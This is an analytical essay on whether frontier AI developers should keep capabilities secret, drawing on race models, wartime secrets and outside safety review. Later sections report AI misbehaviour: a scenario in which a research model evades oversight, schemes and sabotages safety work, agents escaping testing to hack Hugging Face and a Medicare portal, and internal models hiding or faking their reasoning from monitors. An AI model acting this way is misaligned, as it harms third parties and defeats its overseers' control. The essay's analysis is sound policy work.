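If AI systems take over much of the work of AI research, a small lead might grow instead of closing, which is the scenario that worries Stix and colleagues. Developers' beliefs matter as much as the truth, since a company that expects a narrow lead to be decisive will behave as if it were. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that people who expect fast and predictable progress probably also expect a narrow lead to be decisive. They give the example of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government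 could forecast fairly well how long the work would take, and by 1944 it was spending 0.4% of GDP on the project and was less inclined to wait for safety calculations.

They conclude that publicity suits the early, uncertain stage of a technology and secrecy suits the final stage. This rule is hard to apply because nobody can tell in advance which stage is the final one, and companies have a commercial reason to think they are in it.

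Enmity is harder to judge. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that he would prefer it. Their answers suggest that enmity ($e$) is below 1 between some of the American companies, although people who regarded a rival's success as no better than a disaster might say the same. It may be higher between the American and Chinese governments. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a state that fears disaster chooses less safety against a rival that fears it less, so one careless competitor is enough to make the others less careful.

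All these models assume that safety work slows development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also holds that building general AI is faster and easier without regard for safety. This is obviously right for some measures. Anthropic gave up sales, for example, when it kept Mythos Preview off the general market. But its alignment review delayed it by only 24 hours. If much useful safety work is that quick, companies have less to gain by cutting it, whatever they know about each other.

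In the 2013 model only the winner can cause a disaster, which fits AI badly. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside companies' systems in 2026, and they did not need to be the best in the world to do so. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model to let the loser's safety count for up to half of the total. Risk then rises whatever the developers know about capabilities, because each side still bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. This result doesn't particularly favor secrecy or publicity, but it means that a developer can't make the world safe by staying ahead and being careful.

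The models have two other limitations that matter for policy. First, both hold capability fixed, so publicity can change how carefully a team works but not how capable it is or how many teams enter. In practice, an announcement may also show rivals which research is worth funding and attract new competitors, and both effects count against publicity. Second, both models assume that information is symmetrical. Neither the private nor the public case covers a company that announces its results while its competitors stay silent, because the competitors know the capability gap and the company doesn't.

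### Rivals who can watch each other

In both models, each team sets its safety level once. Real companies can slow down, see whether a competitor does the same, and speed up again if it doesn't. Publicity helps them see what the competitor is doing, a use that the older models leave out.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed $g$ between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends all profits. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing together at speed $g$.

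If the risk of disaster is low, both firms race, however much each can see of the other's capabilities, so publicity would not help. It also would not help if rivals race regardless, as the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects. If the risk is high enough, the firms can sustain a common pace even when each hides its newest models for a long time, because neither wants to trigger the disaster.

In between, the firms hold back only because each expects the other to notice and start racing if it breaks away. Hidden internal models weaken this threat. If a firm's models become visible only after a lag $L$, it can run at full speed for that long before anyone reacts, gaining a lead of $(1 - g)L$. With $g = 1/2$ and a lag of six months, the lead is worth three months of full-speed development. Beyond a certain lag, the lead is large enough that the firms no longer keep to the common pace. A shorter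 lag makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. As long as there is any lag, mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that an AI model brings neither profit nor risk until the firm deploys it. This assumption favors the case for secrecy, because companies already use unreleased models for their own research. If hidden models help to build better ones, a firm that secretly pulls ahead gains more than Fudenberg and Koh calculate.

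In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) consider firms that can't restart after stopping and that learn of a rival's stop only after a random delay. During that delay, the firm that stopped loses ground to a rival that is still adding to the danger. If news travels slowly enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If firms learn of a stop immediately, that equilibrium disappears as long as the risk eventually outweighs the gain from going further.

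Detecting more quickly that a rival has stopped does not always help, though. Suppose each firm thinks the other might never stop, whatever happens. With little trust, both race to disaster. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because a firm can wait for the other to stop first, knowing it will soon find out. Stopping early makes sense again only when detection becomes even faster.

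These results conflict less with the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues than they seem to, because teams in that model learn how close the race is, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can see whether a competitor is holding back. Rivals learn both from an AI model's published test scores. An outside evaluator could instead report only whether each company was staying below an agreed level. If the companies trusted the evaluator, this would give them most of the reassurance without showing exactly who was ahead. Fudenberg and Koh similarly suggest that firms could commit to revealing internal progress through embedded evaluators from an organisation such as METR.

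### How rivals have reacted to announcements

The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 is one suggestive historical case. The American government knew about the Soviet programme but had underestimated it, and President Eisenhower did not treat speed as a priority until after the launch. An American attempt failed in December, and the first American satellite reached orbit at the end of January 1958. Emery-Xu and colleagues count this as a case where a public demonstration by a close rival set off a race. The launch certainly changed American priorities, but the United States could catch up within four months only because it had already done most of the work.

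They draw the opposite lesson from long-range missiles. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that same month that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds by 1959. The United States built as fast as it could, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. In the view of Emery-Xu and colleagues, the boast failed to discourage the Americans because nobody could check it, and a credible account of Soviet strength might have prevented the race. (Misjudged strength can also lead to war, which is a separate danger.)

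The two cases are related. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on a version of its first long-range missile, so the Americans were reacting to both a real demonstration and an inflated claim. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite South Africa as an example of secrecy that worked. It assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race. But none of its neighbours was close to building one, so a race was unlikely even without secrecy.

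OpenAI's o1 is the usual example of an AI announcement that sped up rivals. OpenAI released a preview on September 12, 2024, and showed that the model improved steadily as it spent more computation on reasoning, but hid the full reasoning from users. The Chinese company DeepSeek presented a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later and released R1, with its weights, on January 20, 2025. DeepSeek's paper on R1 credits o1 as the first to improve results by lengthening a model's reasoning. The announcement probably made some difference to DeepSeek's work.

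But in February 2024, seven months before the o1 preview, DeepSeek had published a paper on mathematical reasoning that described the reinforcement-learning method it later used for R1. Perhaps o1 persuaded the company to put more resources into work it was already doing.

In January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to R1 by writing that the company would bring some releases forward, one of the few open admissions that a company was reacting to a rival. OpenAI released o3-mini four days after R1 shook the stock market, but the timing does not show that R1 sped up the release, because OpenAI had announced in December that the model would come out around the end of January.

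In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google released Gemini 3. This is evidence that competitors affect OpenAI's priorities, but it is poor evidence about capability disclosure, because a company losing users to a better product will respond even if the competitor never publishes a test score.

The 2026 releases add little evidence on this question, since neither GPT-5.5 nor GLM-5.3 was clearly a response to Mythos Preview. Public statements can also discourage racing. Fudenberg and Koh note that when Amodei called in September 2026 for companies to slow frontier development, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. But voicing support is easy, and it doesn't show that any of them slowed down as a result.

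Such sequences can't show what a rival would have done without the news. They also mix several kinds of disclosure, since a release usually gives competitors the news, the test scores and the use of the model on the same day. The sample is probably skewed too, because people remember the announcements that a rival soon matched and rarely write about a company that saw how far behind it was and gave up. The biggest problem is that these sequences only show release dates, while the models of racing are about whether a rival takes fewer precautions. A company might release earlier by cutting its safety tests, but it might equally move engineers from another product. None of these AI cases includes evidence that a developer dropped a particular precaution because it had learned what a competitor's model could do.

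An experiment can at least observe directly how people choose between speed and safety. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 participants for a game of at least five rounds. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised a player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

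The data did not support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% did not behave more safely than those facing 60%, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The more interesting findings come from analyses the researchers added afterwards, so they need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. The odds of a player choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent's unsafe choice. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence for this was weak, and in one version of the analysis the effect was not statistically significant.

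If the first of these findings holds up, evidence that a developer is cutting corners would encourage its rivals to do the same, while evidence of its precautions might make them more careful. This fits Bostrom's view that openness about safety is the least risky kind. The experiment is less useful on capabilities, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, unlike a disaster that hits everyone, and because all the players could follow their opponents' choices. To learn whether secrecy makes people more careful, the researchers would have to rerun the game and hide the opponent's position from half of the pairs.

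## How long technical secrets last, and who learns them first

Real secrets leak, sometimes to the people their keepers most wanted to exclude, whereas in the race models a team's capabilities are either public or permanently private. Four twentieth-century cases had quite different outcomes: Ultra, the intelligence that Britain got from reading enemy ciphers in the Second World War; the nuclear fission results that physicists agreed around 1940 not to publish; the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs; and public-key cryptography, which Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, invented in secret.

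| Secret | Who stayed ignorant | Who found out early | How long it held | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra | Germany, Italy, Japan, the British public | the Soviet Union, from a spy | about 30 years | books by insiders |
| Fission results | Germany, on some points | Soviet physicists, who noticed the silence | about 5 years | an official American account in 1945 |
| Manhattan Project | Germany, Japan, most of Congress, the public | the Soviet Union, from several spies | about 3 years | the bombing of Hiroshima |
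| Public-key cryptography | the public | academics, who rediscovered it | 4 to 6 years | academic publication in 1976 and 1977 |

### Ultra

Harry Hinsley, a historian who worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, reports in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992) that German submarines sank 282,000 tons of Atlantic shipping a month in the four months to June 1941. Bletchley then broke the German navy's Enigma cipher, convoys steered around the waiting submarines, and losses averaged 120,000 tons a month for the rest of the year. When the submarines returned to the North Atlantic in autumn 1942, they were using a new key that Bletchley could not read until December, and losses rose steeply.

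Germany could have destroyed much of Ultra's value by changing its ciphers. To do this, it needed to know only that the British were reading its messages, not how. Hinsley (1993) called the necessary steps "not easy but not impossible". The Germans investigated their suspicions, and the Italians warned them more than once, but the Germans did not believe that anyone could build machines powerful enough to read Enigma regularly.

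The Allies also took care to hide that they were reading enemy messages. The War Department (1943), which ran the US Army, accepted British rules for handling Ultra in an agreement with the codebreakers. A commander had to send out reconnaissance before attacking a ship or position that Ultra had revealed, so that the enemy would have another explanation for the attack. Orders to lower units left out the exact time and place of enemy operations. Commanders had to burn the messages after acting on them and could not risk the source for a brief tactical advantage. The War Department's *Regulations for Maintaining the Security of Special Intelligence* (1944) extended similar rules to the Pacific and Asia.

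British officials wanted to hide Ultra forever. The historian Richard Aldrich explains in *Policing the Past* (2004) that they hoped to use the same methods against future enemies, and feared that Germans would say they had not been fairly beaten. They doubted the secret would last, because anyone who compared British and German records would notice how quickly the Allies had reacted to German moves. So they told official historians the secret, ordered them to write around it, and vetted the memoirs of people who knew. This worked until the early 1970s. Hardly anyone noticed a Polish book about Enigma that appeared in 1967. Aldrich credits insiders who wrote memoirs, more than journalists, with forcing the government to give way.

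The Soviet Union had known much earlier. *The civil servant who spied for the Soviet Union for 15 years* (Markson, 2025) describes newly released files in which John Cairncross, a former translator at Bletchley, confessed to summarising decrypted messages for his Soviet controller. He received £100 for information about a German attack on a Russian town. Moscow had no reason to tell Germany or the British public. People who steal a secret and benefit from it will often help to keep it, so a long public silence is poor evidence that it hasn't been stolen.

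### Whether an AI capability can work like Ultra

Some AI capabilities could be kept secret as Bletchley's codebreaking was. An intelligence service that uses a model to find unknown flaws in another state's networks has the same reason as Bletchley to hide what it can do, because the flaws lose their value when the target repairs them. The service might follow similar rules, breaking in only where the victim would blame a stolen password.

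Most AI capabilities work equally well whether or not others know about them. If competitors learn that a developer has a model that writes software or helps design the next model, they might work faster in response, but they can't disable the developer's model by changing their own settings.

Using a model also leaves traces. Ultra reached only a few senior officers, who could pass up a target to protect the secret. But a company that wants to earn money from a model has to tell customers what the model does. If the company uses the model only for its own research, it may still have to explain why its products are improving so quickly, or hold some improvements back and lose sales. Even Anthropic's limited programme for defenders produced a visible jump in Firefox's security fixes. Ultra is therefore a good precedent for hiding tools of attack and espionage, but a weak one for hiding frontier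 AI in general.

### Physicists and fission

German chemists reported the splitting of uranium in January 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that a chain reaction might be possible if each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms. He asked physicists in America, Britain and France not to publish their measurements. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused and in April reported about 3.5 neutrons per split. Within days, Paul Harteck and a colleague in Hamburg wrote to the German army about the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

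American physicists kept publishing important work until June 1940, when the *Physical Review* printed the discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. After the British protested, the physicist Gregory Breit organised a voluntary system in which journal editors sent him sensitive papers and authors agreed to delay publishing them.

Szilard had more success keeping graphite research secret. He and Enrico Fermi found that very pure graphite could slow neutrons enough to sustain a chain reaction, and withheld the result. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite that was less pure than he thought and concluded that it would not work. The German programme relied on scarce heavy water instead. An American paper might have exposed Bothe's mistake. Historians disagree about how much the mistake mattered, since the programme had other problems.

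In early 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked through foreign journals for responses to his research and found almost nothing on fission. He concluded from this silence that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. A sudden silence from one AI company would reveal less, because most of the leading American companies already withhold their methods whether or not they have found anything remarkable.

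### The Manhattan Project

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay based largely on historians' work, covers what Soviet spies took from the Manhattan Project and how much it helped. It cites Alex Wellerstein's view that the project's security officers had three aims: to keep secrets from Germany and its allies, to keep them from wartime allies such as the Soviet Union, and to prevent the scientists, politicians and public from learning what the project was. According to the essay, the officers broadly succeeded at the first and third aims but failed at the second.

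Soviet agents made up less than 0.1% of the Manhattan Project's employees, but they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall were the most important. Soviet officials received the design of the plutonium bomb from two separate spies, which reassured them that the FBI had not planted a false one. They also received methods for separating uranium, plans of the Oak Ridge plant and a tiny sample of uranium-235.

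The implosion design was especially useful to the Soviet Union because the Western allies had bought up most of the world's high-quality uranium ore. Extracting enough uranium-235 from poorer ore for the simplest type of bomb would have been slow and expensive. The Soviet Union could make plutonium more easily, but a plutonium bomb needs implosion, a much harder design in which explosives squeeze the metal from all sides. By failing to protect that design, the allies made their control of uranium ore less effective. Something similar could happen in AI if a country restricts exports of advanced chips but loses the algorithmic secrets that let a rival do more with the chips it has.

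The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimates that it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without spying, because its physicists were very good. If so, perfect secrecy would have delayed the bomb by two or three years. The historian Michael Gordin doubts that spying saved even that much time, since Soviet scientists had to check everything they received, though he accepts that it greatly reduced their uncertainty. Holloway's estimate seems more plausible to me than no saving at all, because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one.

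The secret was kept better at home, but not perfectly. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) cites the project's declassified official history, which records more than 1,500 cases of information reaching unauthorised people and about 100 of suspected espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943, several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

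### Why the government published the Smyth Report

Five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government released the Smyth Report, a detailed account of how the Manhattan Project had made the bomb. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives several reasons. Some officials believed that citizens of a democracy should know about something so important. Officials also expected the Soviet Union to get most of the information fairly easily anyway. Tens of thousands of former employees now had a story to tell, and an official account could show them what they were free to discuss. The government could also leave out what it still wanted to protect, which journalists and former employees would not have done as carefully.

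General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought only the most technical details would help another country. His critics thought even a general outline would save it time. Gordin considers the critics more right than wrong, because the Soviet Union used the report as a checklist of problems and a textbook for thousands of engineers, and its spies filled some of the gaps.

The report revealed far more than a list of test scores would, because it indicated which methods had worked. It is evidence against publishing an outline of how a developer built a model, but much weaker evidence against disclosing what the model can do.

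### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ showed that in principle they did not need to. The recipient would publish one key for encoding messages and keep a different key for decoding them. Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product, which anyone can use to encode a message. Decoding the message requires the two primes, and nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from a large enough product.

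GCHQ kept both discoveries secret. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT found essentially Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ did not publicly acknowledge its own work until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

GCHQ was ahead of open researchers on public-key cryptography by only about six years on the idea and four on the method, although it kept its own work secret for 27 years. It made little practical use of either during its lead. Academics discovered both independently after the spread of computer networks gave them a reason to work on the same problem. Frontier AI has many more people working on the same problems, with much more money, so independent discovery should take less time.

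### How AI secrets escape

AI secrets now get out by at least six routes:

- Staff movement. In summer 2025, Meta hired a group of researchers from OpenAI. They included Trapit Bansal, who had worked on its reasoning models, and Shengjia Zhao, who became chief scientist of Meta's new laboratory. Nobody outside knows what they told their new colleagues, but a researcher can't forget which experiments failed.
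- Theft. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while he was secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The case did not involve the weights of a frontier model.
- Leaks. The documents that gave away Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 got out because Anthropic had failed to secure them.
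- Copying a model from its outputs. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. This is Anthropic's own account of its competitors.
- Independent discovery. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced two days apart that experimental models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Neither could have copied the other in two days, though both drew on years of shared research.
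- Inference from spending or published results. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the power of large AI data centres. This shows roughly how much computing a company could do, but not what it is training.

These routes deliver different information to different people. Staff movement, copying and independent discovery mostly help competitors, while theft helps whoever arranged it. Only leaks and inference are likely to inform the public, and they usually reveal that something exists or how large it is, without the details needed to reproduce it or judge its safety.

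### Foreign spies and the home public

The Manhattan Project is the best evidence for the claim that secrecy keeps information from the home public but not from foreign intelligence services. Harry Truman learned the details of the bomb only after he became president in April 1945, by which time Soviet intelligence had been receiving reports for years. This is partly because a foreign service needs only a few well-placed insiders, while the public needs someone willing to publish. Leslie Groves, who ran the project, also had a reason to keep it secret at home, because he worried that Congress might cut off his money or investigate him after the war. Efforts to catch spies were split between the FBI and army intelligence, which did not get on.

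German and Japanese intelligence failed to discover either Ultra, the Allied codebreaking operation, or the true state of the atomic bomb project. The Soviet Union had unusual advantages because it was an ally and many educated people in the West sympathised with communism, including some of the scientists the project most needed. Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos, was 19 when he volunteered to spy. The historian David Holloway thinks that spying would have helped the Soviet Union more if its leaders had paid more attention to the information they received.

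The historical sample is also unreliable. Historians know about many of the Soviet spies because American codebreakers later read Soviet cables. They are less likely to know about spies who escaped detection, or about programmes that foreign services tried and failed to penetrate.

Unlike the Manhattan Project, AI companies can't censor newspapers, and their employees may leave for a competitor. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that money may motivate more spies in private companies, where the penalties are lower, and that nationalism or a belief in open-source software could motivate others. Companies could screen their staff more strictly, but this can backfire. During the Cold War, the United States deported the Chinese-born rocket engineer Qian Xuesen on unproven suspicions of spying, and he then built missiles for China.

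The claim is more convincing about technical details than about the existence of a capability, because people at home and abroad learn of a capability at the same time when it leaks publicly. A foreign intelligence service has good reason to steal a training method that few newspapers would print, but much less reason to steal records showing whether a model had behaved safely. Rivals could therefore learn how to build a dangerous model while legislators and independent researchers still lack the evidence to judge its risks.

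## What secret development does to outside safety checks

To judge a model's risks, someone has to test the model, read the developer's reasons for thinking it safe, and be free to object if those reasons are bad. A developer can set out its reasons in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. When development is secret, the developer chooses who can test the model, review its reasons, and raise objections, and most of the people it chooses work for it.

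Suppose a model has a well-hidden fault that each reviewer has a 1% chance of finding. If 30 people look independently, the chance that they all miss it is $0.99^{30}$, or 74%. With 300 people it falls to about 5%. But reviewers at the same company use the same tools, read the same internal documents and answer to the same managers, so they may share an assumption that hides the fault. If there is a 20% chance that they all do, 300 of them will miss the fault 24% of the time, and hiring more can't bring this below 20%. Outside reviewers might not share the assumption.

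Employees also find it harder to object than outside reviewers do. An employee who thinks a safety case is wrong may have to argue with the person who sets their pay, and can't ask an outside expert for support without breaking confidentiality.

### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads a research nonprofit, built a longer argument on this in April 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI he means an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, and he thinks there is a good chance that a company will train one before 2030. He reasons as follows:

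1. Companies know about new capabilities well before the public does. He guesses that the gap between a frontier capability first existing and its announcement is typically three to nine months.
2. The leaders of an AGI project will want to keep quiet for longer. They will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and being shut down. Secrecy will also be easier, because AI will do much of the research and fewer employees will need to know.
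3. Only a few dozen people will therefore have the job of finding out whether the AI is trustworthy. A similarly small group, made up of company leaders and some people from the executive branch, will read their reports and decide which worries to act on. It will hesitate to consult many outside experts, since each of them could leak.
4. Some faults make an AI try to stop its developers from noticing and fixing them. If the AI is more capable than its developers and they trust it with wide access, one such fault could be catastrophic. He expects hurried development to produce at least a few.
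5. The most likely result is a superhuman AI that is misaligned, meaning roughly that its goals are not the ones it should have, while the people in charge believe that all is well.

The first premise is the easiest to check. Stix and colleagues collected a few cases from before 2025. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, which imitates voices, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. These delays match or exceed his guess, although they mostly measure the time to release, which can come after an announcement.

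The gap was shorter for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced six weeks after its staff began using it. Anthropic also announced Model 2 without planning to release it at all. So far, contrary to the second premise, companies have not become more secretive about the existence of their best models. However, neither model was AGI, and the leak of Mythos Preview may have left Anthropic with little to gain from waiting.

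The argument depends mostly on premise four. Kokotajlo compares AI to SpaceX's Starship rocket. SpaceX can simulate each flight using well-understood physics, and its rockets have still blown up. AI developers have no comparable theory of which goals a model will acquire in training, and they can't reliably measure those goals afterwards. Engineers also know something is wrong when a rocket explodes, but not when an AI conceals its faults. Kokotajlo's rough odds for various kinds of misalignment are better ignored, because they add up to 95% and include types that are missing from his own list.

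He used to favour secrecy because he thought openness would set off an intense race, won by someone who cut corners on safety or used AGI to seize power. By 2025 he had changed his mind. He believed rivals would race about as hard as they could whatever anyone announced, and that the Chinese government would learn what was happening even if the American public did not. He also decided his view of openness had been too simple, since a developer could tell the public what its systems can do, and let scientists study them and criticise the safety case, without giving terrorists the weights. Finally, he had come to worry more about the concentration of power, even in the hands of well-meaning people.

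His change of mind depends heavily on the claim that rivals will race anyway. If he is right, announcing a capability takes little time away from safety work. If some rivals would have moved more slowly without knowing about the capability, announcing it takes away more, and the history of AI announcements offers too little evidence to tell which is true. He accepts that disclosure would let some bad actors learn things sooner, but thinks that company leaders and officials will exaggerate this harm.

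In return, he expects 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to go into examining the models and their safety cases, if companies accept the reporting duties and outside access he proposes. The same few people would still make the decisions, so more criticism helps only if they listen to it or it reaches someone who can overrule them.

### How a developer could lose control unnoticed

Kokotajlo describes the dangerous kind of fault in general terms. Stix and colleagues give a more concrete scenario, in which a developer assigns a highly advanced model the broad task of improving AI research.

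At first the model does very well, for example by cutting the cost of training to a third. The developer gives it harder problems, more computing power and less supervision. Then it runs into obstacles such as ethics reviews, legal questions and staff who want to change its objective. Whenever it quietly gets around one of these, the research goes faster, so its training rewards the evasion along with the result. It learns that more resources and less oversight help with almost any task, and may come to pursue them for their own sake.

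By this stage the model is scheming, which Stix and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. It could sabotage the safety research most likely to expose it and influence its successors. By the time someone notices, copies may be in use throughout the company and its partners, and the developer may be unable to regain control.

When a company keeps a model to itself, outsiders can't test it as they could if it were on sale. The company also has less commercial reason to put strong safeguards on an internal model, because no customer will see it misbehave and safeguards often make a model less capable. Researchers sometimes work with versions that never refuse a request, and companies consider these versions too dangerous to sell.

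Faster progress would also leave less time for safety checks. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that better algorithms make AI training three times as efficient each year, and suppose that an internal model raises this to nine times. Since $9^{1/2} = 3$, a year's worth of ordinary progress would then take half a year. (They call this tripling the rate of progress, but on an exponential scale it is a doubling.) If new models arrive twice as fast, staff have half as long to examine each one before the next takes over its work.

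Stix and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is speculation, because companies had published so little about how they use their own models. Anthropic has since narrowed at least one gap by reviewing Mythos Preview for 24 hours before staff could use it. The scenario also requires the model to get away with many small evasions in a row before anyone connects them, which seemed less far-fetched after the summer of 2026.

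### Kantrowitz on secret projects

Having few reviewers would matter less if they were very good, but Kantrowitz (1989) argued in *The Weapon of Openness* that secrecy makes a project's own people worse at judging their work. Kantrowitz, a Dartmouth engineering professor who had chaired an industrial research laboratory, was writing about Cold War military technology.

Kantrowitz distinguishes ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people protect for prestige, politics or money. Critics can attack a cherished error at conferences and in journals when the science is open, but in a secret project the dispute becomes an internal political fight, conducted in scientific jargon, and the side with more power wins. Secrecy also hinders new ideas, because an inventor usually has to persuade people outside a hierarchy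 before anyone inside it will listen. He thinks openness matters most when a project attempts a large advance, because planners can't foresee the errors.

The mistaken belief that most tempts a frontier developer is probably that its newest model is safe enough to use. Giving up that belief could mean abandoning an expensive training run and losing its lead. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, staff might propose a redesign that would let them monitor an AI's high-level thoughts but would take time and money and produce a weaker system. It would then be convenient to conclude that the AI probably isn't thinking anything terrible.

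Kantrowitz admits that secrecy can work in an emergency. The scientific organisations created at the start of the Second World War recruited people with the habits of open science, and for a short time such people may not tolerate colleagues who use secrecy to get ahead. He thinks the corruption comes later. This makes his theory hard to refute, because he can explain any secret project's success by saying the project was still new. He also gives few examples, and admits that researchers like him start out biased towards openness.

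GCHQ is hard to reconcile with the argument that secrecy makes organizations deteriorate. It had been secret for decades when it discovered public-key cryptography, years before academics did, although it then made little use of the discovery. Ordinary companies also routinely develop products in secret without deteriorating, but they learn about many of their mistakes when customers start using the product. A company that uses a model only internally also lacks that correction.

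He proposed a fairly modest remedy, which was for the government to fund open research alongside but independent of its secret programmes. In missile defence, for instance, the design of a particular decoy would stay secret, while academics openly studied how well anyone can tell decoys from warheads. The public could then judge official claims without seeing the secrets. In AI, outsiders could likewise publish research on how to detect deception in models without knowing exactly how any company monitors its own.

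### The Hugging Face attack and the Medicare intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents escaped from the test environment and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that about 1,200 agents worked together and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Metz and Stone add in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an unreleased model carried out most of this activity.

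| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in testing reach the open internet, and a team at OpenAI notices |
| About July 9 | An agent tries to leave its test environment |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent system has hacked it |
| July 18 to 19 | OpenAI staff find signs of the escape in the company's logs |
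| About July 20 | The two companies first discuss the attack; Hugging Face has already called the FBI |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public that its agent was responsible |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a technical report that includes the warning signs from May |

Most of the July dates come from Satter, Seetharaman and Cai's *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, which relies partly on unnamed people familiar with the investigation. OpenAI said the article contained several inaccuracies but did not identify any.

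The timeline supports the worry about too few reviewers better than the worry about deliberate concealment. OpenAI told the public within about three days of its staff finding the signs in the logs, but they had taken a long time to look. Two of the unnamed sources told Satter and colleagues that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had published its announcement. Others said that the company often runs several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. Hugging Face, an outsider, noticed the problem first, but only because it was the victim.

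The May warning is more troubling. A team inside OpenAI saw agents reach the internet more than six weeks before the attack, and the company later admitted that such signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The public heard about this three months after it happened. An outside reviewer who had known in May would have had time to object, though nobody can say whether they would have understood the warning any better than OpenAI did. No public evidence shows that a powerful person at OpenAI dismissed it, so the lack of an earlier response may have been one of Kantrowitz's ordinary errors.

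An intrusion into a portal of Medicare, the American government's health insurance programme for older people, took much longer to come out. OpenAI's agents got into the portal in June, the company discovered this in August, and it notified the government in September. The delay before discovery again suggests weak monitoring. After the discovery, though, the government could not investigate or check its own system for damage until OpenAI told it about the intrusion.

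### Unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic

On November 24, 2026, Mills reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. Her sources said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones had repeatedly hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

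The article cites more than two dozen anonymous people familiar with the internal debates. It doesn't say how many worked at each company or which tests they had seen, so a reader can't tell whether "impossible to control" describes a few bad results or a consistent pattern. Alarmed employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But two dozen is a lot of sources, and the companies did not deny the main claims in their published replies. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

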